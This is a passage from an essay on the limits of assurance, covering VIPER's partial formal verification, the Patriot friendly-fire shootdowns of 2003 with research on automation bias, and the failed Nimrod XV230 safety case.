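If each level provably implements the one above it, then the gates provably implement the top-level specification. The argument fails if any link between levels is unproved. NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a Texas firm, to check the links, and Brock and Hunt (1991) reported the results in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

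| Link | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Argued by hand, then proved by machine | Complete, after corrections |
| Major-state machine to block model | None | Abandoned in favour of a direct link from the top level |
| Top level to block model | Partly worked out by machine, then inspected by hand | Incomplete |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with selected inputs | Incomplete |
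| Gates to finished chip | Tests of the chips | Outside the reach of proof |

Cullyer argued the first link by hand in three weeks. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to redo it with HOL, a program that makes every logical step explicit and checks it. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) describes the resulting proof, which took six months and more than a million steps. The work exposed errors in the major-state machine that the hand proof had missed. For example, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one the chip had just fetched.

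The finished chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. But this meant that the chips could also contain errors that were absent from the model, which the proof would not detect. Cohn's proof was long, but it did not show that VIPER could add correctly, because both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit.

The next link in the proof did involve addition. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, Cohn (1988) worked out by machine what the block model does for each type of instruction, in more than seven million steps. She did not prove that the results match the top-level specification, because that would have required theorems about bit strings that nobody had yet developed in HOL, and she thought the research interest too small to justify the effort.

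The top-level specification extends two 32-bit numbers to 33 bits, adds them, and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. The block model adds the numbers without extending them and keeps the last 32 bits. The answers must agree, because carries move only to the left, so the extra bit cannot affect the others. This case is easy to argue informally, but Cohn found the match much less clear in others. The designers read through her results and saw no obvious errors.

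Pygott checked the gate design against the block description using a method called intelligent exhaustion, in which a simulator runs both and compares their outputs. To save time, the engineer marks some inputs as "unknown". For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. If the tests together cover every possible input, the method is as good as trying them all.

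The shortcut is impractical for arithmetic circuits because checking the final carry of an adder for n-bit numbers takes roughly 2^(n+2) tests, which is 64 for 4-bit numbers but 17 billion for 32-bit ones. The team therefore divided the arithmetic unit into eight 4-bit slices, simulated them, and relied on ordinary engineering argument for the whole unit. More than 6,000 test patterns revealed some errors that Pygott thought conventional simulation would almost certainly have missed, but nobody proved that the patterns covered every case.

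Brock and Hunt also found gaps in the top-level specification. It left out resetting the chip and the automatic stop when the memory fails to reply, although both matter for safety. It also did not define signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that VIPER's "add" instruction gives the sum of two integers. They concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", but accepted that the team had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking.

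Computational Logic was developing its own verified processor, which the review compares favourably with VIPER throughout. This is a reason for only a little caution, because Cohn had reached a similar conclusion while working under contract to RSRE. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie adds in *Knowing Machines* that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

### What no proof could cover

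Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that even a complete chain of proof would have left a gap at each end. The top-level specification may misstate what the designers intended, and any description of a physical chip leaves something out. Later proofs about neural networks have the same two gaps.

Writing the descriptions can introduce errors too. RSRE had supplied part of the block model as a diagram, and Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines when she turned it into formulas. She deduced plausible results from the faulty version and found the mistake only later, while looking through the work unsystematically. The proofs also assumed normal operation, for instance that nobody reset the chip during an instruction.

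Cohn thought people could still use the word "verified" if they also said which levels they had compared, which features they had left out and what they had assumed. Some later announcements give part of this information. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, about a processor with built-in memory protection, names the checking tool and the language of the specification that defines "correct". A buyer who doubts that specification can find it and read it.

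### How the claim reached customers

RSRE's published claims were stronger than its results. The summary of *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (Cullyer and Pygott, 1987) presented VIPER's gate-level designs as formally proved to match the specification at the top, but the full paper made clear that part of the chain of proof was still unfinished. Journalists omitted this qualification. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* described it as "failsafe".

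Charter Technologies, a small firm in Worcester that sold development tools for VIPER, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it" in its brochure of December 1987. The registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE used the same words. Cohn thought this might be loose wording, since nobody can prove anything about a physical chip. She objected more strongly to an engineering consultancy's statement that VIPER's gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to its specification. She wrote that this could be called false, depending on what "proven" meant.

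Kershaw was more careful about the physical chip than about the design. He wrote in his 1987 report that "proof" has no meaning for an object that may wear out, but also that formal techniques had shown that the design implied the top-level specification. *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* (Kershaw, 1989) went further and claimed "a complete chain of proof" from gates to specification. RSRE had Cohn's 1988 report by then, so this claim is harder to excuse than the earlier ones.

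His fullest defence is the foreword he wrote for Brock and Hunt's review. He conceded that the HOL proof was incomplete, but said the team was confident in the design because of "careful (but informal) argument, simulation, and testing of actual chips". He argued that intelligent exhaustion erred on the safe side, because it might reject a correct circuit but should never accept a wrong one. But he admitted it depended "too much on human assiduity for comfort", so Pygott had developed a replacement, which in August 1989 confirmed most of the gate-level design of a later version, VIPER 1A.

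The designers had also put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into making the design correct. VIPER 1A chips could run in pairs, with one checking the other, and RSRE was paying for a second, independent gate-level design in a different technology.

All this is a good reason to have confidence in VIPER, but a weaker defence of the word "proved". Kershaw was right that nobody can prove a physical device correct. However, Brock and Hunt had asked about the gate-level design, which is a description and so can be proved correct.

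### The lawsuit

Charter signed its contract with the Ministry in 1988, and VIPER sold badly. According to a press report that Windley (1990) posted to a mailing list, Charter complained that it did not see Cohn's findings until mid-1989, a year after RSRE received them. The Ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words used" about VIPER's dependability, and that nothing is absolutely fail-safe.

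In January 1991 Charter began a High Court action against the Ministry. One of its allegations was that the Ministry had misrepresented VIPER by describing the design as proved. The Ministry denied this and required the firm to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter ceased trading on May 2, and the case ended without a hearing. In June the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the consequences of the Ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability. Hansard (1991) records that the minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer.

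In 1987, MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof, and in this case one nearly had to. The Ministry's written defence is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Ministry would have argued that VIPER was proved or that "proved" meant less than Charter thought.

### Three standards of proof

For the logicians and computer scientists who build programs like HOL, a proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed mechanical rule. Most mathematicians publish looser arguments that persuade expert readers but leave out routine steps. Engineers commonly settle for confidence based on analysis, simulation and tests. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) traces the formal standard to the authority of logic and the looser one to the authority of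 mathematics. He later wrote a book on the subject, *Mechanizing Proof*.

Martyn Thomas, who ran the software firm Praxis, defended VIPER on these grounds after the suit collapsed. He argued that if only the logicians' kind of proof counts, then "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable". Three American computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, had used a similar observation in 1979 to attack program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and use it, and that nobody will do that with a million-step printout. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called their paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", but he agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing. He preferred short ones that people write and understand.

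The VIPER case supports the logicians' view of machine checking, since HOL caught errors that Cullyer's hand proof had missed. Thomas's argument also doesn't justify the claim that VIPER was proved. Cohn reports that the designers themselves understood "verification" to mean complete, formal proof in an explicit logic. The work also had gaps by the mathematicians' standard, because checking 6,000 cases without showing that there are no others omits a necessary step rather than a routine one.

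The Ministry adopted the same distinction in April 1991, while Charter's suit was still pending. In Defence Standard 00-55, an interim standard for safety-critical software, it defined "formal proof" and "rigorous argument" separately and stated that the second was no substitute for the first. Charter's customers had no such definitions in 1987, so an engineer choosing a chip for a railway signal could easily have read "proof" as a promise that the design contained no mistakes, whichever of the two the writer meant.

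### What harm the claim did

The dispute arose from a claim about VIPER rather than from an accident. At the time of the lawsuit nobody had found a design fault in the chips, which, as MacKenzie notes, had received unprecedented scrutiny. Cohn feared that people in charge of dangerous equipment would take "verified" as an assurance that the design could not fail, but there is little sign that they did. Only one defence project and one civil project, a signalling system for Australian railway crossings, had adopted VIPER. Most potential buyers preferred familiar processors, even with their known bugs.

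The demonstrable loss was Charter's money, and the word "proved" was only part of the cause. VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses, and government policy prevented the Ministry from requiring contractors to use it. More accurate advertising would not have changed either fact. Charter's managing director, Digby Dyke, also blamed the liquidation partly on the Ministry's refusal to extend or renew other contracts unrelated to the chip. But if Charter had read "partly proved, extensively simulated", it might have invested less in VIPER or negotiated a cheaper licence. RSRE's apparent failure to pass on Cohn's report promptly probably mattered as much as the wording, because Charter would have learned from the report exactly which links in the proof were missing.

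## Patriot missiles in 2003: a successful system and misplaced trust

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system apparently stopped every ballistic missile it fired at, but it also killed three allied airmen within two weeks. The Army had trained its crews to trust the system, and investigators later listed that training as one of the causes of the deaths.

Raytheon designed the Patriot in the 1970s to shoot down aircraft, and later upgrades allowed it to intercept ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where two soldiers watch symbols move across a digital map. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries.

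### How a battery identified its targets

The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and a computer classifies the track, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The computer uses the object's flight profile and other features, including its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. This signal is a coded radio challenge from the battery, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

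John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system's semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while its automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it.

The logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, in skies that may be full of friendly aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile was too fast and complex for operators to control each step. Hawley mainly criticises automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing. Operators could halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight, but they had few other ways to influence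 the system's decisions.

### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board the aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that the Patriot crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had shot down an Iraqi missile the day before.

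The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory causes found by the RAF's board of inquiry. Programmers had based the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were very broad and a Tornado descending to land met them.

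The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

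The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and US investigators found no negligence. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) correctly attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder but omits most of what the British board found, including the faults in the Patriot's rules and software.

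### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the battery's radar, but nobody was hurt. Allied aircrews already feared Patriots. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who described pilots manoeuvring violently, dropping decoys and radioing for help when a Patriot radar locked on to them.

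On April 2, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the battalion command centre labelled it as one. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

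Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

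The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but they may agree on how the error spread. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. If this happened, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation. Three independent sources that each give a false alarm one time in a hundred would all do so together only one time in a million. If the same interference causes all their false alarms, they will do so together one time in a hundred.

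### A success against missiles, a danger to aircraft

A week after White's death, the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency told a Senate panel that the Patriot's performance had been "very good" and that the agency was well along in "demonstrating its reliability". The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes sceptics who remembered 1991, when the Army claimed 45 Scud interceptions. The Army later reduced the claim to 24, and a congressional study found good evidence for no more than four.

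The record for 2003 is stronger. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth engagement probably succeeded too. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths, though they were slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight. The board called the missile defence "a substantial success".

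The same board found that the Patriot's operating methods, displays and software did not suit the war. The system was largely automatic, and its operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nine missiles arrived over thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Suppose the system recognises every real missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. Over 40,000 sorties, it would produce about four false targets. With nine real missiles, the chance that a "missile" on the display is real would be 9/13, or about 69 percent. With 400 real missiles and the same error rate, it would be 400/404, or about 99 percent. Training crews to fire whenever the missile symbol appears might be reasonable with 400 missiles but reckless with nine. If the error rate were one in 1,000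 and there were nine real missiles, there would be about forty false targets, and fewer than one "missile" in five would be real.

The error rate per observation has to be far lower. With about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, several radars could observe the same sortie, and the board estimated that there could be millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With four million observations, keeping the number of false targets to four would require an error rate of one in a million. This assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic because an aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply to any battery it passes.

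The actual loss rate also depends on the denominator. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is the rate a pilot needs when deciding whether to fly near a battery. An operator deciding whether to fire needs the rate per engagement, and the figure that alarmed the Army was two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18 percent.

When a Patriot display showed an "anti-radiation missile", the warning was probably even less likely to be correct. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports Central Command's list of the weapons that Iraq fired at coalition forces and Kuwait. The list contains only ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile. If it is complete, every Iraqi anti-radiation missile shown on a Patriot display was a false alarm. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known this three days into the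 war, but the people who set the criteria knew roughly what weapons Iraq had.

Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. But the crews did not think they were shooting at aircraft. The computer had labelled both jets as missiles, so a rule against firing at anything labelled "aircraft" would not have saved either one.

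### Hawley's account of unwarranted trust

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out why crews had shown what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the problem to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking that operators could handle it. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and trainers did not teach crews about it. After the apparent success of 1991, the Patriot community encouraged "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the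 Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a personal stake in this explanation. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board separately reported that the Army trained crews to trust the system.

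Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed experts and watched Patriot units train. This is good evidence of what the Army taught, but it does not show how much the soldiers who fired on the Tornado trusted their display. They relied on the computer when they fired, but a crew that privately doubted it and obeyed the rules would have fired too, so training crews to "fire when the criteria are met" instead of to "trust the system" would probably not have saved anyone.

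### Experiments on overreliance

Automation bias is psychologists' term for unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with fully reliable gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that usually, but not always, alerted them to problems. When the aid missed a problem, students using it missed the problem 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

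A good record can make people less watchful. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did other flying tasks while automation monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. A Patriot that went weeks without an obvious mistake was closer to the constant condition.

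In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested people's trust in a robot during an apparent emergency. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a meeting room, taking a wrong turn for half of them. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar back exit rather than the door the participant had used to come in. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it make a mistake. They may have guessed that the fire was staged, or assumed that the building's owners had approved the robot. The second possibility resembles the situation of the Patriot crews, who had reason to believe the institution that had vouched for their machine.

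In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to that of the Patriot crews. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice. People with almost no knowledge of AI tended to distrust the advice, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance on the advice also depended on how the researchers described its source.

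More recent experiments have found that people rely too much on language models. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with a model's advice. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9 percent on average. Despite their training, those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent.

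Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first of their three experiments, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern.

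These studies make Hawley's account plausible, but most of their participants had more to go on than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had little besides its display. The students could read accurate gauges, the people in the smoke knew another way out, and the doctors could draw on their own medical knowledge.

### Whether better-calibrated operators would have held fire

Ding argues that the deaths resulted mainly from the way the Army and Raytheon developed the Patriot's software. They fixed the requirements early and tested the system with operators late, when changing the design was difficult. He thinks that operators with more experience could not have reduced the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the computer.

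The Tornado case largely supports him. A working transponder would have prevented the shooting, and narrower criteria or a proper data link probably would have too. None of these depended on the crew's attitude. The strongest evidence against him is the RAF board's view that a short delay would probably have prevented the shooting. A crew that knew how often the missile symbol was wrong might have used more of the minute it had. But waiting could have been fatal if the missile was real, and the crew could hardly have calibrated its trust when nobody had given it an error rate to weigh against that danger.

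The people who could have supplied that information had less excuse. Coyle told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that joint tests had revealed problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. Mode 4 IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. The misplaced trust of developers and commanders, who left known faults in place, therefore probably did more harm than that of the soldiers at the controls.

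The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge. If Hawley is right, the officer in the command centre needed to know, or remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode. Better training might then have saved White by teaching the officer how the system worked, rather than by making him more suspicious of it. If Central Command is right, even a sceptical officer would have faced reports from two batteries that seemed to confirm each other.

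### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the invasion, and no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction prevented further mistakes but left little defence against a missile that arrived too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley wrote that the Air Force still controlled Patriot engagements as of 2017.

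The RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems and more control for Patriot operators.

The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that it requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so crews no longer have to put their launchers on standby to stop automatic firing. The experiments on automation bias suggest that consent alone is a limited safeguard, since an operator can approve whatever the computer recommends.

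The Army changed its training less than its equipment. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the courses and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications, but the Army did not make the courses much longer and kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

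## The Nimrod safety case: assurance on paper

Some of the people who built and tested the Patriot knew about faults that nobody explained to its crews. A safety case should expose such faults, because the people responsible for a dangerous system have to write down what could go wrong with it and why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers and officials spent four years on a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. The year after they finished, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

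### From reactors to aircraft

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry, and Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. They spread to chemical plants after the explosion at Flixborough in 1974, which killed 28 people, and the accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976. On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 of the 226 men on board. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, which led to safety cases for offshore platforms and gave enforcement to the Health and Safety Executive (TÜV Rheinland, 2018).

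Under purely prescriptive regulation, the regulator writes detailed rules and the company follows them. Under a safety case regime, the company decides how to argue that its installation is safe enough, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British regime, says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rules alone could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. He also points out that Cullen wanted both rules and safety cases.

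The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The ministry's definition required a safety case to provide a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use and environment.

### A fuel leak near a hot duct

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For an old patrol aircraft with a fuel tank close to a duct carrying hot air from the engines, the main claim might be that the risk of an uncontrolled fire in the bay between them is acceptably low. The argument might be that such a fire can happen only if fuel enters the bay, the fuel touches hot metal, and the crew cannot put out the flames.

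| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel rarely enters the bay | Pressure tests on the pipe couplings | The tests used new couplings, and these are thirty years old |
| Fuel in the bay rarely touches hot metal | Drawings of the insulation around the duct | The insulation has worn since the designers drew it |
| The crew can put out a fire | Tests of the extinguishers | No extinguisher reaches this bay |

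Suppose fuel enters the bay on one flight in 1,000, touches hot metal on one in 100 of those flights, and the extinguisher then fails one time in ten. An uncontrolled fire will occur on one flight in a million, or one in 100,000 if there is no extinguisher. If engineers then add air-to-air refuelling equipment that spills fuel into the bay on one flight in 50, the risk without an extinguisher rises to one flight in 5,000. The coupling tests would be as accurate as before, but they would no longer support the claim that fuel rarely enters the bay.

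### The loss of XV230

The real Nimrod had fuel close to pipes at about 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire suppression system. Its manufacturers created the danger in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the main hot-air duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added a further hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes the fire aboard Nimrod XV230 on September 2, 2006. Eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute, the fire had breached the hull and the cabin had lost pressure. The crew sent a Mayday call and turned towards Kandahar, but they had no way to reach the fire.

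The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so he relied on photographs, recovered recording equipment and an earlier board of inquiry. He had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel, but was less certain where the fuel came from. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source, and a leaking coupling the second most likely.

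### How three organisations approved the safety case

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third and finished in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In the Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and says that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

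BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, so together they covered less than 70 percent of the hazards. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

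The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work. The team approved BAE Systems' reports without reading them carefully, then graded the outstanding hazards itself, rating H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later said they had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable". He thought they should have chosen a higher rating, which would have required further action.

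QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the main handover meeting and then approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew that it existed. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

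In his report, Haddon-Cave assigns the third phase of the safety case to the Ministry's team. BAE Systems had left the fire hazard open, and the Ministry's staff declared it tolerable. Haddon-Cave therefore oversimplified when he said in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturer.

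### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Such a record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the fleet averaged one fire of this kind every thirty years, it would still have a 37 percent chance, e^(-1), of going thirty years without one. Even at one fire every ten years, the chance would be about 5 percent, e^(-3).

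These figures are also valid only if the risk stayed constant, but the Nimrod had changed. The early years of its record could not show whether the permanent refuelling equipment was safe, because British Aerospace did not fit it until about 1989. The aircraft were also ageing, and the RAF used them more heavily from the late 1990s.

People who already believe that an aircraft is safe may treat its safety case as a document to finish rather than an investigation that could prove them wrong. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Cullen's view that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The Ministry's definition made this purpose harder to remember, because it described a case "that a system is safe". Under a literal reading of that definition, a team that found the Nimrod unsafe would have failed to produce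 a safety case.

By 2004 the Nimrod's managers were treating a signed report as assurance, when assurance should have meant confidence that had survived a test. Each organisation could cite another's work to justify its own confidence. The project team had BAE Systems' reports and an independent adviser's approval, but the adviser had not read the reports.

Other safety cases had the same problem. Haddon-Cave found that consultants sometimes wrote safety cases for aircraft they had never seen, and that auditors checked whether people had followed the process rather than whether the argument was sound. Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

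### The reforms and the role of money

Haddon-Cave recommended changes in eight areas, including procurement, personnel and the care of old aircraft. He wanted an independent airworthiness authority, and he wanted the services or the regulator to write a single concise safety case for each type of aircraft, with a major contribution from the front line. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to show that they were about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

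He proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). This is better than a case that the system is safe, because it makes clear that risks remain. But "confirmation" still suggests that the writers know the answer before they start.

In December 2009 the defence secretary told Parliament that the government was creating a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Ministry may never have used the new name widely, and did not keep it for long. A later UK government manual calls the documents Air System Safety Cases and devotes a chapter to the mistakes made with the Nimrod safety case.

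Renaming the safety case would probably not have saved XV230, because the people responsible were also short of money and time. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the Ministry told its logistics organisation to cut output costs by 20 percent in about five years, abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and let full airworthiness audits lapse. An internal review warned in 1998 that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave judged these pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss. He added that XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006 if its replacement had not been so late.

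The fire risk would have been the same without a safety case. But BAE Systems' engineers had listed the hazard, and a reader who asked why it was still open might have prevented the accident. The document's approval made that question seem unnecessary. Budget cuts help explain why the project team's managers paid too little attention, but they do not excuse an adviser who approved reports without reading them.

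### Leveson's criticism

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers working honestly can reach opposite conclusions depending on the task they are given. An engineer asked to show that fuel stays out of the bay may look up the test certificates for the couplings, but is more likely to read the maintenance crews' leak reports if asked to find out how fuel could get in.

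If Leveson is right, better staff and more time would not fully solve the problem. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown it is extremely difficult or impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The criticism also matters outside aviation, because researchers have proposed assurance cases for military autonomy and safety cases for AI models.

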